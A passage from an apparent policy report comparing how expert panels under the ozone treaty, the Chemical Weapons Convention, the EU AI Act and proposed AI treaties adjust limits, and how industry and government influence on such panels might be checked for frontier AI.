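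There is a stronger case that the panels sped up what followed. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the treaty, the policy scholar Edward Parson argues that the technology panels were central to the rapid tightening after 1987. Many of their members were engineers from companies that used CFCs. Electronics firms, for example, cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and had assumed that they would need another chemical to replace it. Their engineers found that they could often clean with water or stop cleaning altogether, which sometimes saved money, and the panels helped to spread such solutions. On this account, substitutes became cheap partly because of the panels, so the panels and cheap substitutes are not rival explanations for the rapid tightening.

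The slower phase-out of HCFCs suggests how much a panel's influence depends on costs. Industrial countries banned CFCs nine years after first limiting them. The parties first limited HCFCs in 1992, but industrial countries did not ban them until 2020, and even then they allowed small amounts for servicing old equipment. HCFCs are less harmful than CFCs, which explains some of the delay. But companies had also just spent heavily on HCFC equipment, and the panels' findings could not reduce the cost of abandoning it early.

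Frontier AI looks more like HCFCs in this respect, and may be a harder case. Its developers are competing to sell the capabilities that a treaty might limit, and nobody has found a cheap substitute for a more capable model. An adjustment clause would make it easier for the parties to act on a finding, but they would still have to be willing to do so.

### Nerve agents outside the lists

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to use any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented. Three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. A chemical missing from the schedules is still illegal as a weapon, but inspectors are much less likely to look for it.

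States can change the schedules by a simplified procedure when the change is technical or administrative. Any member may propose such a change. The head of the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and its Executive Council of 41 states then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after members are told. If any member objects, the full conference of members decides, and it can do so by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

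States first changed the schedules in this way after a poisoning in Salisbury, England. On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok nerve agent. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Soviet scientists had developed the Novichok agents in secret, and none was on the schedules.

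The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents in October 2018. Russia separately proposed adding five groups of chemicals. In January 2019 the Council backed the Western proposal but not Russia's, because OPCW staff had concluded that one of Russia's five groups did not meet the criteria. Russia then objected to the Western proposal, which stopped its automatic approval. After Russia dropped the disputed group, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

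The procedure worked fairly well in very bad political conditions. Britain and Russia had to agree only on which chemicals belonged on a list, not on who was responsible for the attack, and the treaty already had criteria for listing chemicals. Russia's objection delayed the agents' addition to the schedules by some months but could not prevent it.

The experts did less well. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, revealed the existence of Novichoks in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in 2008. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the reports before the treaty's 2013 review and said it had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed or what they could do. States with secret knowledge had not shared it, and some governments preferred not to publicise the recipes. Novichoks therefore reached the agenda only after an attack. An AI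 panel would be in a similar position if it had heard about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model but had no results it could cite.

### The EU's adjustable threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold for the most capable AI models based on *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ *floating-point operations* (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

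The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, by a *delegated act*. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law in all 27 countries. The Commission can add tests and other indicators of capability in the same way.

Compute is only a stand-in for capability, so the threshold will sometimes miss a dangerous model. The Act therefore lets a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts send the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel can do this when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is as capable as the models above the threshold. The Commission can then investigate the model and, if it meets the criteria, place it in the stricter class, whatever its training compute. The developer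 can contest the classification.

An alert lets experts on the EU panel bring up a single model immediately instead of waiting for a review of the numerical threshold. The Montreal Protocol has no equivalent, since its panels report to meetings of the parties. However, the EU panel can only trigger a decision, which the Commission makes and the courts can overturn.

The Act is less useful as evidence of what the United States and China might accept. EU members had already given the Commission power to make detailed rules in many fields, and they share a parliament and a court that can restrain the Commission. The United States and China have no such shared institutions.

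### What reached the Geneva summary

The closest thing to an agreed text from the first Global Dialogue is a summary that its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, published in September 2026. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the summary is not binding. Governments did not negotiate it, so it records the co-chairs' understanding of the discussion.

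The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging implications. The second is that countries differ greatly in computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to catch up. The third is that governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four includes a capability figure, a limit or a commitment to testing.

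The UN Panel's findings were more prominent in the meeting itself. In the closing session, the Estonian co-chair said that the Dialogue "began with evidence". He repeated the Panel's message that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to verify and govern them, and said that the talks on safety had returned to the role of evidence in "a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards". These remarks come from the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. António Guterres had also called for common baselines in Geneva, and did so again in November, according to a United Nations transcript of another session. The co-chairs' areas of convergence include neither common baselines nor common technical standards.

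IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, lists the four priorities Guterres set in Geneva as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Only capacity clearly became an area of convergence. The Panel may have helped by reporting that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, but governments had ranked capacity first in their written submissions before they saw the report. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Many countries there worry more about being left without AI than about its most dangerous uses.

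Timing also limited the Panel's influence. The Panel released its report on 1 July, five days before the meeting (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), so ministries had little time to study it, let alone revise their positions.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars of what governments said in Geneva, finds more disagreement than the summary suggests. The statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the G77 and China did not mention human rights, although it is one of the four areas of convergence. The analysis also finds very little in the statements about a forum that could prevent AI from threatening peace or security. In the scholars' view, universal access to AI is the one recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

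The July report therefore seems to have changed the summary very little. It gave delegates common facts to cite in speeches, but governments did not have to accept or reject them. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs as noting that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". It suggests that the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, use the Panel's work to guide the 2027 consultations, by which time governments will have had months to read it.

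### Draft treaties with a technical body

Frontier AI has no treaty limit to adjust yet, so the nearest equivalents are researchers' drafts. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, found 49 proposals for new AI institutions but left open which rules should govern updates to an institution's mandate as AI develops.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, has published one of the most detailed proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than developers had used for many models public at the time. American and Chinese inspectors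 would both have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in person. Smaller runs would need no permission.

These numbers would have to fall over time. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant at that rate, the limit after *t* years would have to be

10²⁴ / 3^*t* FLOP.

It would drop to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. After 4.2 years it would reach 10²², the level below which the draft leaves developers alone. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, partly to prevent this.

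Limits on hardware would have to change at the same time. The draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. At full speed, such a cluster would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which would make a secret run of that size impractical. If the technical body lowered the limit to 10²³ operations, the same cluster could reach it in 73 days.

The technical body's director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

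The emergency power would matter mainly after a sudden advance, since thirty days of ordinary progress at the rate above would reduce the compute needed by only about 9%. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. After such a discovery, a limit set the previous month could permit far more dangerous models than its drafters intended.

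| | Who can start a change | Who decides | What one objecting government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Any party | All parties, by two-thirds if necessary | Vote against it, but not opt out |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Any member | The Council, if no member objects | Send the decision to the full conference |
| EU compute threshold | The Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | Seek allies to block it |
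| MIRI draft, emergency change | The director-general | The director-general for 30 days, then the United States and China | End it after 30 days, if it is one of the two |

The director-general can change a limit temporarily, which no panel in the other three systems can do. But the MIRI emergency limit lapses if either power does nothing, whereas an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol stays in force until the parties change it again. Article III of the draft also gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but does not make clear whether a member could use it to end an emergency change early.

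Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They settle for limiting compute because inspectors can measure it in advance. They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of vague words, and cite the 1974 cap on the yield of underground nuclear tests. The long dispute over Soviet yields weakens that example. Inspectors inside a data centre should be able to measure compute more easily than seismologists could measure explosions, but only if both governments let them in.

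*New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a less restrictive proposal, under which developers could cross a compute threshold but would then face strict oversight and audits. Someone would still need the authority to move the threshold.

### Whether states would delegate this power

One objection is that no great power would let an international official decide how capable its AI may become. The United States voted against the membership of a UN panel that can only write reports, so it is unlikely to accept one that can change legal limits. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. *International AI Institutions* also notes that American policy has shifted from treaties towards non-binding agreements, which governments can abandon more easily.

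American law adds a difficulty. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not enforceable law in the United States. The judges doubted that the Constitution would let Congress hand lawmaking to an international body. Congress had already avoided much of this problem in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out whenever the parties tighten the Protocol's schedule. A future AI treaty could rely on a similar domestic law.

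The ozone treaty shows that the simplest form of the objection is too broad. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all accepted a rule that let other governments bind them by vote without their consent. But they gave that power to the parties collectively, not to the experts. The power also covered only the size and timing of cuts in chemicals they had already agreed to control, and they could see that substitutes were on the way.

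Governments may also fear that they would stop while others continued. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter outsiders, so the agreement would not need every country to join. This is a fair answer to worries about smaller states, but it does less to reassure the United States or China about the other, since each would be inside the coalition and could veto a tighter limit that threatened its lead.

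The veto makes delegation easier to accept, but it weakens the treaty most when the two powers disagree about new evidence. If a Chinese laboratory discovered a training method that needed much less compute, for example, the director-general could lower the limit that day. China could then let the change lapse a month later, and American developers would have good reason to demand the same freedom.

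## Influence of companies, governments and funders on panels

The more a treaty depends on a panel's findings, the more companies and governments can gain by influencing them. *Capture* occurs when those who staff, fund, inform or appoint a panel distort its findings in favour of their own interests. This can happen without bribery or dishonesty, since an engineer who has worked with one chemical for twenty years may sincerely doubt that any alternative will work.

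Capture can happen through four routes:

| Route | How it works | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is appointed | Whoever selects the experts picks people with convenient views or an interested employer | Members' positions follow their employer or nationality more closely than their field |
| Who supplies the data | A company or government shares favourable results and withholds the rest | Independent measurements differ from the supplier's, mostly in one direction |
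| Who pays | Members or staff avoid findings that could cost them a grant, a salary or a travel budget | Topics or conclusions change when a funder arrives or leaves |
| Who edits or delays | Officials soften the wording, or hold up a report until a decision has passed | Drafts lose findings although the evidence has not changed |

These signs justify suspicion but don't prove influence. The seismologists of 1959 all took positions that matched their nationality, but they may well have believed their own arguments. Editing is easiest to observe at the IPCC, where delegates cut findings in front of the authors.

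### Industry engineers on the ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol's technology panel had to judge whether factories could do without particular chemicals, and the people who knew most about this worked for companies that made or used those chemicals. According to *A critical review of the Montreal Protocol* (Gareau, 2010), the panel included no CFC makers, but they could sit on its technical committees, which assessed the substitutes in detail.

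CFC makers turned out to be cooperative, and the committees nearly agreed on a complete phase-out in almost every use. Gareau thinks money explains much of this. The largest makers were developing substitutes, some of which earned up to ten times as much as CFCs, and a ban would favour those companies over smaller competitors. Engineers from companies that used CFCs but did not make them had less reason to defend the chemicals.

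The committee on halons, the gases used in fire extinguishers, had no equally good substitute to recommend and could not agree that a complete phase-out was possible. Industrial countries nevertheless stopped producing halons by the end of 1993, two years before they stopped producing CFCs, mainly because users wasted less and drew on large existing stocks. The experts had been too cautious, but this doesn't show whether they were biased or simply wrong.

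Industry experts still serve on these committees. UNEP's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* lists a co-chair who is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes HCFCs and other chemicals the treaty controls. The manager's declaration of interests is on the same page, so a delegate can take the job into account when reading the committee's advice.

### The methyl bromide exemptions

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that destroys ozone. Farmers used it to clear soil of pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40% of the world total.

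The committee that assessed substitutes had 65 members in 1994, including manufacturers that had no plans to sell an alternative. These manufacturers and many users fought for a report that would find no alternatives, and attacked the report when it came out. According to Edward Parson's history of the treaty, which Gareau quotes, the committee's leaders met the kind of obstruction they had expected from CFC makers in 1989 but had never experienced from those who later joined. The committees had similar rules, so the difference was probably due to what their members had to sell.

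But the manufacturers could not dictate the findings. In 1995 most members thought the world could halve production by 2001. By 1998 the committee had found alternatives for 95% of uses.

In 1997 governments agreed to end most uses of methyl bromide in industrial countries by 2005, but allowed "critical use" exemptions. For CFCs, an exempt use had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government only had to find that losing it would cause "significant market disruption" and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. DuPuis and Gareau (2008), in *Neoliberal Knowledge*, see the dispute over methyl bromide as part of a wider shift from expert judgements of the general welfare towards claims by private interests.

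UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) explains how the committee judged requests. The committee checked whether alternatives existed, whether users had cut emissions as far as they could, whether they could draw on stocks, and whether the country was working on substitutes. It asked governments for missing information and sent its assessment to the main technology panel. The panel then recommended the request, declined to recommend it, or reported that it could not assess it, and the parties made the final decision. The experts also had to judge economic feasibility, although the parties had never agreed on how to measure it. The parties had discussed a threshold of $24 per kilogram, weighted by damage to ozone, but had not adopted it.

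UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) gives the amounts for industrial countries:

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved | US share of approved amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 60% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 77% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 88% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 91% |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0% |

The American exemption for 2005, the year of the ban, was 9,553 tonnes, or about 38% of US use in 1991. This exceeded the previous limit, since the treaty had already required a 70% cut by 2003. American companies also held about 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004, but the committee had no information on stocks when it judged the first requests.

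The most serious complaint is about a change in the committee's advice. Gareau (2017), in *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance?*, reports that in 2003 the committee recommended rejecting the American request for strawberry fields, citing more than 200 studies of alternatives. That November, an American delegate warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition" in the United States that supported such treaties. In March 2004 the committee recommended approval, and an EU delegate compared the process to an auction.

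Gareau treats the reversal as a result of American pressure. New information may also explain it, because governments could submit more until the end of January 2004 and the committee held an extra meeting in February to consider it. Outsiders found it hard to tell which explanation was right. At a consultation in Buenos Aires before the March meeting, governments had already asked for full transparency about how the panel reached its recommendations.

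Growers also influenced the evidence. The California Strawberry Commission funded economists at the University of California, Davis, to study how far a ban would disrupt the market. The US government relied on studies that predicted high costs, although others predicted low ones. Gareau cites later research finding that Californian yields, acreage, exports and revenues all rose as methyl bromide use fell. This supports the low forecasts, but the phase-out was gradual, as the United States had wanted, so the later research does not show that a complete ban in 2005 would have been painless. One real difficulty for growers was that methyl iodide, the replacement they had long expected, left the market in 2012 because it was so toxic.

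Experts who worked for governments also had a stake, as company employees did. The committee's membership list for June 2004 includes two people from fumigation companies and none from a manufacturer. Five of the 39 members worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency or Department of Agriculture, while the US government was making by far the largest request. The committee's rules barred members from discussing a request they had helped to prepare, but they could still discuss competing requests from other countries.

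The weak legal test and American pressure on other governments probably explain the exemptions better than bias among the experts does. The committee opposed much of the American request at first, and the parties could have refused the request whatever the committee recommended.

In 1995 the main panel proposed shrinking the committee and checking whether its experts represented companies that sold alternatives to methyl bromide. By 2024 the committee had 18 members and much less to do. For 2025 it received a single request, for 2.85 tonnes at a Canadian strawberry nursery. The disclosure rules also changed. In 2004 the co-chairs kept members' disclosure forms. Governments updated the disclosure rules in 2006 (UNEP, *Decision XVIII/19*) and revised the conflict-of-interest guidelines in 2012 (UNEP, *Decision XXIV/8*). The secretariat now publishes the declarations (UNEP, *Methyl Bromide TOC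 Members*), and members of the main panel renew theirs every year (UNEP, *TEAP Members*).

### The UN Panel's members, donors and staff

The Council on Foreign Relations says four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Other members have business ties outside the United States. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a majority state-owned Russian bank, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in China. No member is listed as an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic.

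The limit of two members per nationality does little to restrict American companies, because the four employees count as nationals of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. Each company may have at most two members, but there is no limit for industry as a whole. Four members out of 40 cannot impose a finding, although they may know more than their colleagues about how companies train and test models.

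Governments tightened the disclosure rule during the negotiations. A draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in early June only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, but the United Nations draft of 24 June required it, and the final General Assembly resolution kept the requirement. The duty covers financial, professional and personal ties that might bias a member, and it continues after appointment. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it does not specify who should review them or when a member should withdraw from a discussion.

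The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names four donors in its July report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the founder of eBay set up. The secretariat writes that the Panel could not have done its work without them. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the report gives no amounts or conditions, does not separate money from help in kind, and includes no declarations of members' interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. A simple note below their own article discloses that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has also received money from the Omidyar Network, and that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the Panel.

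The secretariat may be a more important source of influence than the donors. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat and handles the fundraising. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* confirms that the office also helped review the candidates. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which had also reviewed candidates.

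UN bodies have interests of their own. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes them competing for shrinking donor funds and lobbying governments for a larger role in AI. Governments therefore wanted the UN to give the Panel only administrative and logistical support.

The Panel has some protection. The three staff who help with drafting come from the United Nations University and answer to the Panel on content. Members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A reader could still look for findings that favour more work for the UN, such as the July report's description of a UN-based platform as a promising option. That idea may well have come from the members, but a published record of drafts would make its origin easier to check.

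### Why AI companies have more influence

AI companies have more control over the evidence than CFC makers had. An electronics firm could test for itself whether water cleaned circuit boards in place of CFCs, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model.

Companies also pay for some of the tests that outsiders use. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the mathematics test that both AI panels cite, and had access to many of its problems. Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch later conceded that it should have been more open. A panel that cited the score without knowing about OpenAI's funding and access could have mistaken it for a fully independent result.

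Experts are also hard to separate from the companies. Few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them have worked for a developer. Some who leave keep shares in their old employer, and many university researchers depend on companies for grants or computing power. Barring current employees from panels would therefore remove only the most visible ties.

The direction of any bias is also harder to predict with AI companies. A maker of methyl bromide always gained from a finding that farmers needed it, but an AI company may want to exaggerate its model's abilities to investors and play down the risks to regulators. It might also exaggerate a risk if the resulting rules would burden its competitors more. A panel therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that company figures are always too low or always too high.

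### Influence from governments

Governments can influence panels by the same routes, beginning with nominations. Ukraine objected to the Panel's Russian member because of ties to the state. The United States objected to the selection as a whole. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that an American delegate criticised the "nontransparent" method and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The criticism of the method is partly fair, since UN offices screened the candidates and the Assembly then voted on a complete list. But American scientists also depend on federal grants, so the worry about state influence extends beyond authoritarian countries.

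Some attempts at influence are open and harmless. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Anyone can compare that request with the Panel's later reports.

Governments can also put pressure on a panel by cutting its funding, as the United States did when NASA ended its support for IPCC staff, or by threatening to leave a treaty, as the United States hinted it might over methyl bromide. The UN Panel is less vulnerable to an American threat to leave, because the US government already opposes it and has no veto over its text. The Panel is more vulnerable in the months before the General Assembly reviews its mandate, when members who want it to continue may avoid offending governments.

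A refusal to share evidence is the hardest form of state influence to detect. The US government will not release details of its framework for testing unreleased models, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting security, American companies or its own bargaining position. Whatever the reason, a panel has to write its report without the test results.

### Whether industry experts should serve

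Supporters of including industry experts can point to the CFC committees, whose members knew which substitutes worked in factories. A panel without such people may misread a test or overlook a cheap safeguard that every developer knows. Excluding them also gives companies an easy reason to dismiss the findings as the work of outsiders.

Opponents can point to methyl bromide, where manufacturers used their seats to delay. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, since a strict limit would restrict the product they sell. The Convention on Biological Diversity allows experts with conflicts of interest into an expert group only when it cannot otherwise find the expertise it needs, and only under certain conditions.

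A panel can get most of companies' technical knowledge without giving them control over the wording. The UN resolution lets the Panel consult outside experts informally, so company staff could answer technical questions and correct factual errors while Panel members wrote the findings about those companies' products. CFC makers similarly advised the technology panel without sitting on it. Informal advice is less visible than membership, so the Panel would need to publish whom it consulted and on what.

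### How well the remedies work

The most common proposal is to publish experts' declarations of interests, and practice varies widely. Tucker and colleagues, who favour publication for the UN Panel, note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of declarations, while the IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

Disclosure alone can make biased advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The effect may be weaker on a public panel, where scientists have more reputation to lose than volunteers in an experiment. The methyl bromide figures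 are not clear evidence that disclosure helps, since approved amounts were already falling before governments updated the rules in 2006.

**Recusal** means that a member withdraws from discussions in which they have an interest. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members were recused. Excluding the voters with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have reversed any majority. Recusal might matter more in a panel that works by consensus, where one member can block a sentence.

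The rule also needs someone to enforce it. The Convention on Biological Diversity now has experts promise in advance to withdraw if a conflict is established. The UN Panel could do the same and lose little expertise, since company employees would miss only the discussions that concern their employers.

The best evidence on mixed author teams comes from comparing the ozone committees, but it is only suggestive because the chemicals differed so much. Mixed teams worked well when some members stood to gain from substitutes and badly when manufacturers had nothing else to sell. A team on frontier AI would therefore need people with opposing interests, such as employees of two competing developers and an evaluator that neither company pays. Experts from the competing developers may still both oppose regulation of their companies.

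A panel with many donors can survive the loss of one. When the United States stopped contributing to the IPCC in 2017, European governments paid more and the work continued. There is little evidence that having several donors changes what a panel finds. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling contributions so that no government's money is tied to a particular output.

The ozone treaty's fund paid for experts from developing countries to attend meetings, but the others had to find their own money, usually from their employers. This favours people whose employers have a stake in the outcome. In 2004 a meeting cost the fund about $5,000 for each expert it supported, so paying for the other 27 members would have added roughly $135,000, which would be a cheap way to attract more independent experts.

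Among safeguards, independent replication has the strongest record, because it can reveal an error whatever its cause. The joint nuclear explosions of 1988 ended a dispute over Soviet tests that no declaration of interests could have settled. In AI, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch tested the public version the following April and got about 10%. The two results came from different versions of the model, and probably from different amounts of computing and different sets of problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI was dishonest. Even so, a panel should not assume that a company's figure applies to the version the public can use.

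Replication also works when a panel cannot find neutral experts, which is likely in AI. Replicating results on unreleased models still requires the developer's consent. A panel can put some pressure on developers by refusing to assign high confidence to any result that nobody outside the company has repeated.

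## Which parts carry over to frontier AI

Three older assessment panels and the two that now cover AI compare as follows.

| Panel | Mandate | Way of agreeing | Update cycle | Guard against capture | Record in negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Review climate research | Governments approve each line of the summary | 6 to 7 years | Committee reviews declared interests | Helped start the 1992 climate convention |
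| Montreal Protocol panels | Answer the parties' questions | Experts settle the text | At most 4 years | Published declarations of interests | Informed faster CFC phase-outs |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Design a seismic network | Joint trials | Three trials from 1984 | Countries check one another's readings | Supplied the core of the test-ban monitoring system |
| Safety Report | Review general-purpose AI | Chair and writers decide | About a year, plus Key Updates | Outside reviewers | No treaty to inform yet |
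| UN Panel | Review research on civilian AI | Broad consensus of 40 members | A year, plus thematic briefs | Disclosure, limits by nationality and employer | Little visible effect on the Geneva summary |

Six features of frontier AI make it hard to copy the older panels. Capabilities double within months, companies keep much of the evidence secret, two countries build almost all the leading models, and many capabilities have military value. Governments have not agreed on a unit for measuring capability, and there is no treaty for a panel to serve.

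The Group of Scientific Experts is the closest precedent, because it dealt with a military subject, included two rival powers, and worked for most of its existence with no treaty talks under way. But any country with a seismic station could record a nuclear test, because seismic waves cross borders, while an unreleased AI model stays on its developer's servers.

### Mandate and evidence

The rule that a panel reports evidence and leaves policy to governments applies to frontier AI unchanged. It is especially useful between rivals, since each would suspect that a recommendation favoured the other.

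The Montreal Protocol lets treaty parties set the questions, and this practice can carry over to AI with some changes. AI has no treaty parties, so the governments in a negotiation would have to submit the questions. Each side should probably get a fixed number that nobody else can veto. Otherwise the United States and China could each block questions that might embarrass their own companies.

Governments protect information that has military value, which limits what any panel's mandate can cover. The Group of Scientific Experts could study how to detect a nuclear explosion without learning how the bomb was built. An AI panel could report whether a commercial model passed an agreed cyberattack test without describing the attacks. This approach fails for systems that armed forces build for themselves, because governments will not let rivals test them.

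The IPCC's method of reviewing published research can't be the only source of information on the strongest models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. There is much more now, but outsiders still can't study models they have no access to, and even public access may not be enough. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one way to check a model's honesty is to analyse its internal activity while it answers. For closed models, outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them deeper access than ordinary users have.

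Joint trials carry over to frontier AI if the evaluators can go to the model. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) suggests that trusted intermediaries, which could be national AI safety institutes, collect test results and usage data from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise them before publication. But an intermediary in only one of the two leading countries would not satisfy the other. Pairs of testers, one from each country, would be closer to the joint nuclear tests of 1988. Governments might fear that foreign testers would learn secrets, though Ho and colleagues think information-security rules could partly solve this problem. Paired testing seems feasible for models close to public release, but it is unlikely for models that developers intend to keep in-house, at least while the US government accuses Chinese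 firms of copying American ones.

### Agreement and timing

Line-by-line approval does not work for capability figures because it is slow and gives either leading power a veto over findings about its own companies. Government review of drafts carries over if it has a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, and experts make the final decision.

The UN's Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which has 31 member countries, already works roughly like this. Governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the text. The General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which gives them some political standing. Pouget and colleagues think this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety standards. They are probably right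 about a report on AI as a whole, but a short table of test results is much narrower, and UNSCEAR looks like a better model for it than the IPCC.

The practice of recording dissent carries over unchanged. Ireland's representative added a brief note to the 2024 interim Safety Report saying that its general tone was "excessively negative". The note did not burden the other contributors, and readers could judge the complaint for themselves. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of diplomats and experts that February, similarly recommends explaining the assumptions behind experts' disagreements. It also recommends a small core writing team with real authority, which would be easier to arrange for the Safety Report than for a panel of 40.

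The older update cycles are all too slow for frontier AI, because each is many times longer than the doubling time of AI capabilities. The Montreal Protocol's method of fixing the deadline for updates in the treaty carries over if the interval is much shorter.

More frequent publication leaves less time for checking. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the UN Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. That is a serious weakness in a brief that interprets an incident, but it matters less in a note that only lists test results, because another laboratory can check each result separately.

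### Treaty links and capture

Adjustments like those under the Montreal Protocol would carry over to frontier AI only with changes, and only once there is a treaty. The Protocol's parties could tighten a limit by changing a number because everyone already measured chemicals in tonnes. For AI, participants in the February meeting found no shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds or evaluation methods.

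Training compute is the easiest quantity to inspect, but it is a poor measure of capability. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Time horizons measure capability more directly but mostly cover software tasks, and the Epoch index has no natural unit. A treaty would therefore need an annex that specifies the test tasks, tools and number of attempts, and that the parties can adjust as tests become outdated.

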